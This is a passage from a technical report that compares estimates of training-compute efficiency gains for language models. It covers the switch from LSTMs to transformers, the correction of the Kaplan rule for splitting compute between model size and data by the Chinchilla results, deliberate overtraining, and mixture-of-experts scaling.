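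This makes it risky to extend the LSTM's curve. In a much larger LSTM, the recurrent layers would contain most of the parameters, and the loss might fall at a different rate, though not necessarily a faster one. Gundlach and colleagues tried LSTMs with two layers, which did worse at every size and had a lower exponent.

The extrapolation also assumes that the LSTM's loss keeps falling toward 1.9. Gundlach and colleagues supported this assumption by letting the irreducible loss vary in the fit, which gave values near 1.9 for all three architectures. But the fitted LSTM curve is still at about 4.8 at 10¹⁷ FLOP, far above any plausible irreducible loss. If the LSTM's limited state kept its loss from falling below some value higher than 1.9, the extrapolated gain would be too low.

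Most of these problems with the LSTM would make the transformer's gain look too large. The short sequences may have the opposite effect, because a transformer reading only 128 tokens has little distant text to use. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) reproduced several important results about transformer scaling using models with two layers and a context of 100 tokens. That supports using small transformers in experiments like this, though it does not test whether the LSTM curve would continue.

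### Other estimates of the gain

Droppo and Elibol provide the closest independent comparison of scaling exponents. They trained LSTMs and transformers to predict the next moments of sound in up to 23,000 hours of recorded voice commands. The transformer's exponent was 0.197 and the LSTM's was 0.167. The LSTM did better at small sizes, but the transformer improved faster as compute grew. The same irreducible loss fitted both architectures.

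The speech experiment agrees in direction with Gundlach and colleagues' results, but the difference is smaller. The LSTM's exponent was about 85% of the transformer's on speech, compared with 75% of the early-style transformer's on text. If the speech ratio also held for text, the gain at the 2023 budget would be about 130x instead of 1,400x. This calculation holds fixed the LSTM's loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP and the transformer's compute. The speech result shows that a plausible LSTM exponent could lie outside the 25% range that Gundlach and colleagues tested, but it doesn't correct the 1,400x figure, because speech and text may well scale differently.

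Ho and colleagues' estimate is far lower. In the March 2024 version, the term they added for transformers lowers the reducible loss by 4.6%, equivalent to a 7.2x compute gain (95% interval 3.3x to 45.7x). These figures assume a budget of 10²⁵ FLOP. At 10²² FLOP, the central estimate is 6.6x.

The formula gives every architecture the same scaling exponents, so the estimate barely changes with the budget and can't reflect the growing advantage that Gundlach and colleagues found. The conversion from loss to compute also relies on the very low exponents that Whitfill criticized. The comparison group contains every non-transformer architecture in the data, including some more recent than the LSTM.

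Gundlach and colleagues originally cited Ho and colleagues for a 60x gain from switching from LSTMs to transformers. But the only similar number in the March version of Ho and colleagues' paper is 61x, which they quote from Hernandez and Brown. That figure compares a 2014 translation network with a 2017 transformer, so it comes from a different task and includes any other improvements made during those three years.

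Sanderson and colleagues also use translation results, comparing the training compute reported in the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer. The smaller transformer used 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, while a competing system used 7.7 × 10¹⁹, about 23 times as much. The larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP and performed similarly to a group of convolutional networks that used 1.2 × 10²¹, about 52 times as much. From these comparisons they estimate a gain of 20x to 50x.

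The curves from Gundlach and colleagues' experiment predict larger gains at these two budgets, about 90x and 175x. I calculated these figures with the transformer's compute fixed and without adjusting for Kaplan and colleagues' advice. Some disagreement is to be expected, because the historical results compare transformers with convolutional networks on translation quality, while the experiment compares them with LSTMs on loss. The historical comparison with a group of networks that work together should also make the transformer's gain look larger, because such a group uses a lot of compute. Nothing in the historical results suggests that the fitted curves underestimate the gain.

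| Source | Comparison | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM and modern transformer, at losses of 5.3 and 4.4 | 7.9x and 29x |
| Gundlach and colleagues | LSTM and transformer scaled on Kaplan and colleagues' advice, 2023 budget | 352x |
| Ho and colleagues, March 2024 | Transformers and all other language models in their data | 7.2x (3.3x to 45.7x) |
| Hernandez and Brown | Translation network of 2014 and transformer of 2017 | 61x |
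| Sanderson and colleagues | Published translation systems | 20x to 50x |

Most of this evidence is compatible with a gain of roughly 10x to 60x at 2017 compute budgets. A gain of several hundredfold at 2023 budgets is plausible if the LSTM's scaling exponent is right, but that estimate depends almost entirely on one set of small experiments.

### Whether attention earned the gain

The gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured from switching from an LSTM to a transformer reflects all the differences between their models, not only how each uses earlier text. Their LSTM had a single layer, while their transformers had up to 16 (calculated from the published width and depth ratio), and each transformer layer included a feed-forward network.

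Some evidence suggests that attention itself matters. Kaplan and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on the same data with the same context length, then compared their losses at each position in the text. The LSTMs did as well as the transformers on early tokens but fell behind on later ones, where there was more earlier text to use, as you would expect if their limited running state was the problem. The comparison matched models by number of parameters, not by compute, so it doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain.

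A better test is to keep the running state but modernize everything around it. Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) did this in *xLSTM Scaling Laws* with xLSTM, a recurrent architecture that some of them had helped develop. Its state is a grid of numbers instead of a single list, so it can hold more information, but the state still has a fixed size and the model has no attention. Like a transformer, xLSTM has many layers that alternate with feed-forward networks, and it can process the tokens of a training text in parallel.

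The xLSTM study compared 292 transformers with 380 xLSTM models, all trained with the same recipe. The models had 80 million to 7 billion parameters. The largest run used 8.5 × 10²² FLOP, more than 400,000 times the compute of Gundlach and colleagues' largest transformer run (our calculation). xLSTM reached a lower loss than the transformer at every compute budget tested.

The two architectures also improved at nearly the same rate. With 22 training tokens per parameter, the exponent was 0.050 for the transformer and 0.047 for xLSTM. With more data per parameter, the exponents differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. These values are lower than Gundlach and colleagues' because the formula leaves out the irreducible loss, but their ratio is still informative. xLSTM's exponent was about 94% of the transformer's, while the older LSTM's was only 75%.

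Beck and colleagues attribute xLSTM's lower loss to its using less compute to carry information through text. Their main experiments used sequences of 8,192 tokens, for which attention requires a lot of compute. With the same total compute, a developer could train a larger xLSTM model than transformer on a similar amount of data. When each architecture used its best model size, loss varied with size in almost the same way for both. The advantage might therefore be smaller on short texts, although xLSTM still had an advantage at 2,048 tokens, the shortest length they tried.

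The result deserves some caution because xLSTM's developers ran the comparison. Their transformer was a standard Llama 2 design without the more efficient forms of attention that many newer models use. They also measured only the loss, which averages over all tokens and could hide a weakness at recalling specific details from far back in the text. Still, they trained hundreds of models across a wide range of sizes, and the small difference in exponents makes it hard to believe that a model needs attention to scale well.

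Other research also suggests this. Shen and colleagues (2024) found that several architectures without standard attention scaled about as well as transformers (cited in Beck and colleagues). Poli and colleagues (2024) found that hybrids, which combine attention with layers that need less compute, could do better than transformers alone (also cited in Beck and colleagues). Bansal and colleagues (2022) found little difference in how quickly transformers and models combining an LSTM with a transformer improved with more data (cited in Gundlach and colleagues).

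None of this means that researchers could have achieved the same gain in 2017 without attention, because the developers of xLSTM could borrow from years of work on transformers, including their layer structure and training methods. But a large part of the gain attributed to the transformer may come from features that a recurrent network can share. If so, the old LSTM's low exponent reflects that particular design and how Gundlach and colleagues trained it, not recurrent networks in general.

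## Balancing model size against data

Gundlach and colleagues give two estimates of the transformer's gain, 1,309x and 352x. They think the factor of 3.7 between the estimates is what developers later gained by using the same compute to train smaller models on more text. This change didn't require a new architecture or optimizer.

The 3.7x estimate comes from a formula with known errors and assumes that developers before 2022 followed one published rule exactly. With better constants and the model sizes developers actually chose, the gain is about 1.6x to 3x for the best-known models of the period.

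### Dividing a fixed budget

Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND FLOP, so a budget of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP can train a model of 10 billion parameters on 217 billion tokens, or one of 50 billion parameters on 43 billion tokens. In the scaling law for loss, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, the larger model has a smaller A/N^α term and a larger B/D^β term.

At the best split, moving a little compute from one side to the other no longer lowers the loss. Substituting D = C/6N and setting the derivative to zero gives:

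αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The best model size therefore grows as C^a, where a = β/(α + β), and the best number of tokens grows as C^(1−a). If the two penalties shrink at the same rate, a is 0.5, and model size and tokens should both grow with the square root of compute. If the data penalty shrinks faster, more of any extra compute should go to enlarging the model than to adding text.

### Two rules for the best split

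Kaplan and colleagues estimated that the best model size grows as compute raised to the power 0.73. With ten times the compute, a developer would make the model 5.4 times as large but train it on only 1.9 times as much text. Because they had found that large models learn more from each token than small ones, they concluded that the best use of a compute budget was to train a very large model and stop long before its loss had finished falling.

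Hoffmann and colleagues estimated a in three ways. First, they trained models of fixed sizes for different lengths of time and noted which had the lowest loss at each amount of compute. Second, they fixed nine compute budgets and varied the model size within each to find the size with the lowest loss. Third, they fitted the scaling law above to all the runs. These methods gave values of 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46, so model size and data should grow at about the same rate. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the usual summary of 20 tokens per parameter.

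By that standard, the largest models of the time were trained on far too little data. Gopher, a DeepMind model from 2021, had 280 billion parameters and about one training token per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues predicted that the best model for Gopher's compute budget would have 40 to 70 billion parameters. They tested this by training Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens with the same amount of compute.

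Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every test. It scored 67.6% to Gopher's 60.0% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and 65.1% to Gopher's 54.4% on BIG-bench, a varied collection of tasks. It also had a lower loss on every part of the Pile, a large collection of texts, although Hoffmann and colleagues warn that a model trained on four times as much data is more likely to have seen some of the test text.

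Chinchilla differed from Gopher in more than its balance of size and data. It used the AdamW optimizer, which Hoffmann and colleagues found gave a lower loss than Adam, the older optimizer used for Gopher. It also had a slightly different tokenizer and mix of training text. Part of Chinchilla's lead could come from these changes. The experiment also doesn't give a compute-equivalent gain, because nobody measured how much compute a Gopher-shaped model would have needed to match Chinchilla.

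### Why the first rule was wrong

Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference between their results and those of Kaplan and colleagues to the learning-rate schedule. Developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end of a run, which improves the final loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for all their runs, so models whose training stopped early missed that improvement.

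This turned out to explain little. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, reproduced the older result and then corrected one thing at a time, using more than 900 training runs with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a dataset of web text called RefinedWeb, the exponent fell in these steps:

| Setup | Exponent a |
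|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues' method | 0.835 |
| Operations in the last layer counted | 0.706 |
| Warmup shortened for smaller models | 0.602 |
| Learning-rate decay matched to each run | 0.571 |
| Optimizer settings tuned for each model size, without decay | 0.497 |

When counting computation, Kaplan and colleagues left out the model's last layer, which produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary. This layer's share of the computation shrinks as models grow, from about 90% of the operations in the smallest model that Porian and colleagues trained to about 10% in the largest.

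Undercounting the parameters in small models makes model size appear to grow faster with compute than it does. Suppose the best model's size grows by a factor of 100 when compute grows by a factor of 10,000, so the exponent a is 0.5. If the count misses 90% of the small model's parameters and 10% of the large one's, size appears to grow by a factor of 900 and compute by a factor of 90,000. The apparent exponent then works out to about 0.60.

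The warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually from a very low value, had a similar effect. Kaplan and colleagues always used a warmup of 3,000 updates, or about 1.6 billion tokens. The smallest models should have finished training before then, but were trained on extra text to complete the warmup. This made the best amount of data seem large at small budgets. Larger budgets didn't have this problem, so it seemed to grow slowly as budgets increased.

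The last correction is to the batch size, the amount of text the model reads between updates. Kaplan and colleagues used about half a million tokens for most runs, which left small models with only a few hundred updates. After Porian and colleagues tuned the batch size and other optimizer settings for each model size, the best ratio stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter at every compute budget they tried, compared with a range of 8 to 1,536 in the uncorrected setup.

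Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, give more weight to how model size was measured. Kaplan and colleagues also excluded the embedding parameters, which store a list of numbers for each token, from their count. Pearce and Song took Hoffmann and colleagues' law, removed the embedding parameters from the count, and simulated models in Kaplan and colleagues' size range. The simulation gave an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, although the underlying law's exponent was about 0.5. They also trained five tiny models, which gave an exponent of 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

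The two papers partly explain different exponents. Kaplan and colleagues first obtained 0.88, then corrected for batch size and got 0.73. Porian and colleagues started from 0.88, which left a larger error for warmup and tuning to explain, while Pearce and Song tried to explain 0.73. Both papers support an exponent near 0.5 and attribute little of the error to learning-rate decay.

### An error in the Chinchilla formula

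Hoffmann and colleagues' own work also contained a mistake, in the third of their methods. The published formula is:

L = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of the data points from the positions and colours of dots in one of the paper's charts. They fitted the formula again and got different constants:

L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2085/D^0.366

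They found two causes. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors of the fit instead of summing them, which made the fitting program stop too early. One of the original authors confirmed this. Their paper also rounds the data exponent from 0.2849 to 0.28, which inflates the data penalty by about 13% at 100 billion tokens.

The mistake affects the recommended balance. The original fit implies about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale. The refit implies about 20, which agrees with the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues used for Chinchilla and obtained from their other two methods. The refit's data exponent of 0.37 matches the value that Whitfill used in his criticism of Ho and colleagues.

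The refit is also uncertain. The constant 2085 has a standard error of 1293, though the exponents are much more precise, at about ±0.02 each. The shape of the formula may also be wrong. *Skaling* (2026) tested an alternative formula on a large set of training runs. When predicting the loss of models larger than those in the fit, the alternative had about a third of the error of Hoffmann and colleagues' formula, but the two did about equally well on the furthest extrapolation.

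### Deriving the gain

Gundlach and colleagues treat the original formula as the truth and ask what a developer would lose by following Kaplan and colleagues' rule. They write the rule as:

N = 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ × C^0.73

D = 4.6 × 10⁴ × C^0.27

At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, their estimate of the 2023 budget, this gives a model of 50 billion parameters trained on 43 billion tokens. The parameter penalty is then 0.09 and the data penalty is 0.43, so about 80% of the reducible loss of roughly 0.53 comes from the shortage of data.

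With the best split, the compute needed to reach a loss L is:

C = 5.4 × 10¹⁹ / (L − 1.69)^6.5

Reaching a reducible loss of 0.53 therefore takes only about 3.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, and dividing the budget by this gives the gain of 3.7x. The table repeats the calculation at other budgets and with the refitted constants. Only the 3.7x is a published figure, and the others are calculated here.

| Budget | Model and data under the Kaplan rule | Gain, original constants | Gain, refitted constants |
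|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ FLOP | 270 million parameters, 6 billion tokens | 1.0x | 1.0x |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 1.2x | 1.1x |
| 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 3.7x | 2.4x |
| 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 500 billion parameters, 100 billion tokens | 11x | 5.4x |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1.2 trillion parameters, 140 billion tokens | 18x | 7.8x |

The two rules nearly agree at 10¹⁹ FLOP. Above that, the Kaplan rule puts too much of each increase in compute into model size, so the gain from replacing it grows with the budget. But unlike the switch to the transformer, replacing it doesn't change the scaling exponent at the best split between model size and data.

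(Gundlach and colleagues also give a simpler power law for budgets above roughly 10²³ FLOP. It leaves out the parameter penalty, and at 10²⁴ FLOP it gives only 9.5x where their full formula gives 18x.)

All these figures hold the compute of the badly balanced model fixed. If the well-balanced model has the 1.3 × 10²² FLOP instead, a model sized by the Kaplan rule needs about 7 times as much compute to match it, again with the original constants. The 1,309x that Gundlach and colleagues divided by 3.7 is closer to this second convention. Dividing it by 7 would leave less than 200x for the transformer and attribute more of the same total gain to rebalancing.

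### What developers really did

A developer could have cut compute 11x at 3 × 10²³ FLOP only if they had been following the Kaplan rule exactly. GPT-3, which OpenAI trained in 2020 with about that much compute, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Under the rule, it would have had about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens.

Under the original formula, GPT-3's reducible loss is 0.31, with 0.06 due to its limited parameter count and 0.25 to its limited data. A well-balanced model could reach the same loss with about 1.06 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-3 used 3.15 × 10²³, about three times as much. With the refitted constants, the ratio is only 1.6.

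The same calculation works for other models of the period (arithmetic, from the published sizes):

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute used relative to the best split, original constants | Same, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 3.0x | 1.6x |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 3.9x | 2.0x |
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 530 billion | 270 billion | 6.3x | 2.9x |
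| PaLM | 540 billion | 780 billion | 3.6x | 1.7x |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.2x | 1.0x |

In the bottom row, the original constants imply that Chinchilla wasted a sixth of its compute, but Hoffmann and colleagues' other two methods supported its design. This disagreement is a reason to prefer the refit.

The older models all wasted less than they would have under the strict rule. Most used about 300 billion tokens regardless of size, which looks more like habit than calculation. It is also somewhat unclear what the strict rule was. Kaplan and colleagues stated it in terms of the compute a run would need with a very small batch, which is less than real runs use. Gundlach and colleagues put the full compute budget into the formula, so they get a larger model than Kaplan and colleagues would have advised.

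Ho and colleagues' own estimate of this gain is 1.75x at GPT-2's scale and 4x at PaLM's. They argue that models were trained close to the Kaplan rule in practice, since GPT-3 had 1.7 tokens per parameter and PaLM had 1.44. But under Gundlach and colleagues' version of the rule, GPT-3 should have had about 0.2 tokens per parameter.

Ho and colleagues also calculated the gain differently. They took the lowest loss that Kaplan and colleagues' formula predicts for a given compute budget, then used Hoffmann and colleagues' formula to calculate how much compute would reach the same loss. The two formulas come from different datasets, so some of the gap may not be due to model size. Still, their 4x for PaLM is close to the 3.6x in the table, which uses a single formula throughout.

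Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know which recipes developers used, and that their figure is therefore not causal evidence. The best estimate for the large models whose sizes are public seems to be a gain of 1.6x to 3x. Even the top of that range is much smaller than the transformer's gain in their reconstruction.

### Why the gain stops

Developers who already balance model size and data well get none of the gain over the Kaplan rule, however large it becomes. A developer can save at most the compute wasted through poor balance, which for GPT-3 was a factor of 1.6 or 3, depending on the constants used.

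Finding the exact optimum also saves little compute for someone who is already close. At 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a model twice the best size, trained on half the tokens, needs about 19% more compute to reach the same loss, calculated from the refitted constants. The mistakes that wasted a lot of compute had the ratio of model size to data wrong by a factor of 10 or more.

Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Bi and colleagues, which found that better training text lowers the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Hoffmann and colleagues also saw signs that the optimal model size grows more slowly at large compute budgets than their rule predicts. Adjusting for these effects could save some compute, but the errors left to correct are much smaller than the one in 2020.

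### Training past the optimum

The best split between model size and data minimizes only training compute. A model also uses compute every time someone runs it, about 2 operations per parameter for each token. If many people will use the model, a developer can save compute overall by training a smaller one for longer. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes models trained on far more than 20 tokens per parameter as deliberately overtrained for this reason.

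The refitted formula shows what this costs. The table starts with the best model for 1.3 × 10²² FLOP and asks how much training smaller models need to reach the same loss (arithmetic):

| Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.3 billion (best split) | 210 billion | 20 | 1x |
| 5.2 billion | 530 billion | 100 | 1.3x |
| 3.4 billion | 1.3 trillion | 380 | 2.1x |
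| 2.6 billion | 3.7 trillion | 1,450 | 4.5x |

Halving the model's size is worthwhile because, although training takes about 26% more compute, processing each token afterwards takes half as much. The savings offset the extra training compute once the model has processed about 330 billion tokens for its users.

Shrinking the model further soon requires far more text, because the parameter penalty grows and the data penalty must fall to compensate. Each reduction in the data penalty takes much more text than the last. Below about a seventh of the best size, the parameter penalty alone exceeds the target loss, so no amount of text is enough. The lower rows are less certain because Hoffmann and colleagues' runs used at most about 500 billion tokens.

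A developer who trains the smallest model in the table uses 4.5 times the minimum training compute. By the same formula, that is a greater excess than for GPT-3, Gopher or even Megatron-Turing NLG. In return, the developer gets a model that takes less compute to run, whereas those earlier models took extra compute to train and also more to run.

Overtraining complicates any measurement of progress based only on training compute. If developers learn to balance model size against data and then deliberately train smaller models on more data than that balance calls for, they can use more compute to reach a given loss even though their methods are as good as before. A fair measure of training efficiency has to compare models at the best split between size and data, or count the compute saved when running the smaller models.

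## Mixture-of-experts

The rule C ≈ 6ND applies to dense models, the ordinary transformers that use all their parameters for every token. A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, so a developer can add parameters while the computation per token stays almost the same.

Estimates of the compute saved by MoE range from less than 2x to more than 40x. Much of the spread comes from differences in how sparse the MoE was and how well the dense model used for comparison was trained. The best-controlled estimate is about 7x at 10²² FLOP for a recent design, and the same formula gives only about 2x for a simpler design.

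### How a token reaches its experts

Most of a transformer's parameters are in its feed-forward networks. An MoE replaces the feed-forward network in a layer with many separate ones, called experts, and adds a small router that chooses a few of them for each token. The attention part of the layer doesn't change.

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, describe the usual router. It multiplies the token's list of numbers, x, by a learned table W and adds learned constants b, which gives one score per expert. It converts the scores to weights that add up to 1 and keeps the K experts with the highest ones:

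output = sum over the K chosen experts of (weight of expert × output of expert)

The weights also make the router trainable. Training can gradually raise or lower the weight of an expert the router has chosen, but it can't gradually adjust the choice itself, which is yes or no.

*Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Ling-mini-beta, an MoE built at the Chinese company Ant Group. In each MoE layer, the router sends each token to 12 of 384 experts, and every token also goes through one shared expert. Each expert has about 2.4 million parameters, so a layer's experts have about 900 million in total, of which a token uses 31 million (calculated from the published dimensions). The whole model has 17.5 billion parameters, but only 0.85 billion are active for any one token. Training compute depends on the active parameters, so it is about 5 billion operations per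 token, instead of the 105 billion it would be if all the parameters were active. DeepSeekMoE, an open model from 2024, is less sparse, with 16 billion total parameters and 2.8 billion active.

Developers have to keep the router from sending most tokens to a few experts, because the other experts would then learn little and the chips that store them would sit idle. Many add a penalty for uneven use to the training loss. Others reassign tokens after the router has scored them, or guarantee an even load by having each expert select a fixed number of tokens.

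### More experts, smaller experts

Tian and colleagues varied the number of experts from 2 to 256 while keeping the computation per token fixed. The loss fell with every increase in sparsity, through the sparsest setting, where each token used 0.8% of the experts. But Zoph and colleagues (2022), cited by Tian and colleagues, found that gains from sparsity shrink quickly beyond 256 experts.

Developers can also make the experts smaller. If a layer has 64 experts and each token uses one, there are 64 choices. Splitting every expert in half gives 128 experts, and a token can use two of them for the same computation, so there are 8,128 possible pairs. *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues, 2024) found that smaller experts lowered the loss, and that making experts as large as the original feed-forward network was almost never the best choice.

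Smaller experts increase the router's computation, because it must score more of them. Krajewski and colleagues count 14 operations per token for each router parameter, compared with 6 for each of the other active parameters. Their formula implies that the router would take about three times as much computation as everything else in a tiny model of width 256 with 4,096 experts, but only about 5% as much in a model of width 4,096 with 1,024 experts. Larger models can therefore use smaller experts with relatively little extra computation, which is one reason the gain might grow with compute.

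Tian and colleagues found that shrinking the experts lowered the loss at first but eventually raised it. The best experts were about 1/24 as wide as a standard feed-forward network at every budget they tried, though larger experts worked better when routing was uneven. They also found a small benefit from shared experts, which can learn what is useful for all tokens, and recommend just one for large runs.

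### The 2x estimate

Gundlach and colleagues include a 2x gain from MoE in their reconstruction of the total saving. They took this number from the literature because MoE models are hard to train and measure at the small scale of their experiments. They say the evidence supports a gain of at most 2x. That evidence includes a study of image models that found slightly less than 2x and a language-model comparison that found considerably less. Gundlach and colleagues set aside a larger gain from another study because it didn't compare models at equal compute.

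*Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (Li, Xuyang and colleagues, 2025) compares MoE and dense models with the same total number of parameters as well as the same compute. This differs from the comparison that matters here and is demanding for an MoE, whose main advantage is that it can have many more parameters for the same compute.

Among MoEs with about 2 billion parameters trained with 9.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, the best used about 20% of its parameters for each token. It beat the dense model by 0.0064 bits per character, a measure of prediction error, but lost by 0.0049 to a second dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives an efficiency gain of about 1.4x. In a comparison of 7-billion-parameter models, the MoE did better on 12 of 16 benchmarks than a dense model trained with 1.9 times the compute.

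Li and colleagues' MoE performed best when it used 20% of its parameters, and worse than the dense model when it used less than about 15% or more than about 48%. This is consistent with Tian and colleagues' finding that sparser models are better. Li and colleagues fixed the total number of parameters, so a sparser model had fewer active parameters, whereas Tian and colleagues fixed the computation per token and made models sparser by adding experts.

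### Two estimates that grow with compute

Forethought argues that MoE gains are larger than 2x and depend strongly on scale, citing 20x at 10²⁰ FLOP and 7x at 10²² FLOP. Although the second figure is lower, the two come from different studies, each of which found that the gain grows with scale.

The 20x figure is Krajewski and colleagues' estimate for MoE layers with 64 times the parameters of an ordinary feed-forward layer. They fitted one scaling law to MoE models and another to dense models, then compared the best run under each. For example, they predict that an MoE with 1 billion active parameters would reach a loss of 2.491 with 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Under their dense scaling law, a dense model would need about 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP to match that loss, or 19 times as much (arithmetic).

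They also report that the gain exceeds 40x above 10²⁵ FLOP. Their published constants give only about 28x at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, although rounding could explain most of the difference.

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models, most of them to test one design choice at a time at budgets of up to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP. They then fitted a formula for the gain itself, which simplifies to:

gain = (A + 0.0163)^(−p)

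p = 0.0761 log₁₀C + 0.117 log₂G − 0.0167 (log₂G)² − 1.23

A is the share of experts each token uses, C is the MoE's compute, and G is twice the model's width divided by an expert's width. For A = 0.031, G = 12 and C = 10²², p is 0.649 and the gain is 0.0473^(−0.649), or about 7.2x. The table applies the formula to other designs, with all values calculated for this report using the logarithm bases that reproduce the published result of more than 7x.

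| Experts used per token | Expert width compared with a standard feed-forward network | Gain at 10²⁰ FLOP | Gain at 10²² FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1/4 | 1.7x | 2.1x |
| 10% | 1/4 | 2.3x | 3.2x |
| 3.1% | 1/4 | 3.3x | 5.3x |
| 3.1% | 1/24 | 4.6x | 7.2x |

The top row suggests that 2x and 7x can both be right. Tian and colleagues' own formula predicts a gain of 2x for a design with a quarter of its experts active, while 7x requires much sparser layers with small experts. DeepSeekMoE, an early model of the second kind, dates from 2024, just after the period Gundlach and colleagues cover. Using 7x would make their total 3.5 times as large, but it would count gains from a design that developers mostly adopted after 2023.

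### A test at full size

The 7x figure is an extrapolation well beyond the budgets used for the fit, so Tian and colleagues tested it on a larger pair of models. They trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model had 7.1 times as many active parameters, so it used about seven times the compute. If the two ended at the same loss, the gain would be about 7x.

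The two models reached similar final losses. The paper's introduction reports a lower loss for the MoE, but its detailed results describe a gap of about 0.01 that the MoE had nearly closed, which means the dense model was slightly ahead. On the refitted Chinchilla formula, a gap of 0.01 at this scale corresponds to roughly 20% of the compute, so the gain might be closer to 6x by this arithmetic. The MoE averaged 45.5 on a broad set of benchmarks, compared with 44.0 for the dense model. But on BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the MoE scored only 35.7, compared with 48.0 for the dense model.

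Both models were trained on far more data than is compute-optimal for their size, with about 164 tokens per parameter for the dense model. The result is therefore most relevant to developers who overtrain their models anyway. It also comes from only one pair of models.

### Why 20x and 4.6x disagree

At 10²⁰ FLOP, Krajewski and colleagues' estimate of the efficiency gain is more than four times that of Tian and colleagues. Tian and colleagues suggest the estimates differ because the other study used sparser layers, a different range of expert sizes, and the same training settings for all models.

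Sparsity explains little of the gap. Krajewski and colleagues activated about one part in 64 of each MoE layer. Putting that share into Tian and colleagues' formula raises the gain at 10²⁰ FLOP only from 4.6x to about 5.5x. Expert size explains even less, since both groups favoured small experts at that budget.

The training settings could matter much more. Krajewski and colleagues used a maximum learning rate of 0.0002 for every model, dense or MoE. Tian and colleagues' formula for MoE models gives a rate about seven times higher at 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly the size of the larger of these runs. Both kinds of model were probably undertuned, and it's unclear which would improve more with better tuning. If better tuning lowered the dense models' reducible loss by 5% and left the MoE models' loss unchanged, the 20x gain would fall to about 9x (calculated from the fitted exponents).

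Krajewski and colleagues also had to extrapolate a long way. Their dense models had only 3 to 85 million parameters, and their largest runs used about 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, nearly 200 times less than the dense run in the example above. Every dense run used more than 180 tokens per parameter, but the 20x figure is for models trained with the best split of compute between parameters and tokens, which uses far fewer tokens per parameter.

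Their fitted irreducible loss is another reason for doubt. They trained on C4 with the same tokenizer as Gundlach and colleagues but estimated this loss at 0.47, while Gundlach and colleagues estimated 1.9. They predict a loss of 1.37 at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which no model could reach if 1.9 is even roughly right. The gain of more than 40x at large compute budgets therefore has little support.

Tian and colleagues' estimate is more credible because they tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget, then tested their prediction on a pair of much larger models. However, they tested the design choices one at a time, assuming that these act mostly independently.

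Other scaling laws are hard to compare because they leave out different variables. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) lists five earlier laws, of which only Krajewski and colleagues' includes expert size and none includes the proportion of shared experts. A gain estimated from any of these laws applies only to the settings held fixed when that law was fitted.

### Does the gain keep growing?

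In 2022, however, Clark and colleagues found that the benefit of MoE shrank as models grew. They trained models with up to 200 billion parameters and compared three kinds of router, including one that assigned experts by a fixed rule based on the token's number in the vocabulary. Even that router helped at every size they tried. But according to Krajewski and colleagues, Clark's fit implied that dense models would overtake MoE models at about a trillion parameters.

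Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens, whatever its size. For a model with a trillion active parameters, that is about 0.13 tokens per parameter. Krajewski and colleagues attribute the predicted crossover to this shortage of data, which hurts MoE models more than dense ones. Tian and colleagues' results support this explanation. At 10²² FLOP, the best split of compute between model size and data gives an MoE about 1.8 times as many tokens as a dense model with the same budget (calculated from their formulas).

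Both later studies found that the gain grows when there is enough data. In Tian and colleagues' formula, the gain for the sparse design in the bottom row of the table rises by about 26% with each tenfold increase in compute. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the gain over a dense transformer would rise by about 15% a year with no change in design (calculated from these two rates). Gundlach and colleagues assume a constant 2x gain, so they find no growth relative to dense transformers, though they acknowledge that the gain from newer MoE designs might depend on scale.

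Krajewski and colleagues provide weaker evidence that the advantage of MoE models over dense ones grows with compute. Their fitted laws imply compute exponents of about 0.065 for MoE models and 0.063 for dense ones (calculated), and a small error in either fit could erase that difference.

*Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives conditions under which adding experts mainly changes the constants in a scaling law and barely changes the exponents, so the gain would be nearly the same at every budget. The experiments suggest that the gain grows with budget up to about 10²² FLOP, but they don't establish that it keeps growing at today's much larger budgets.

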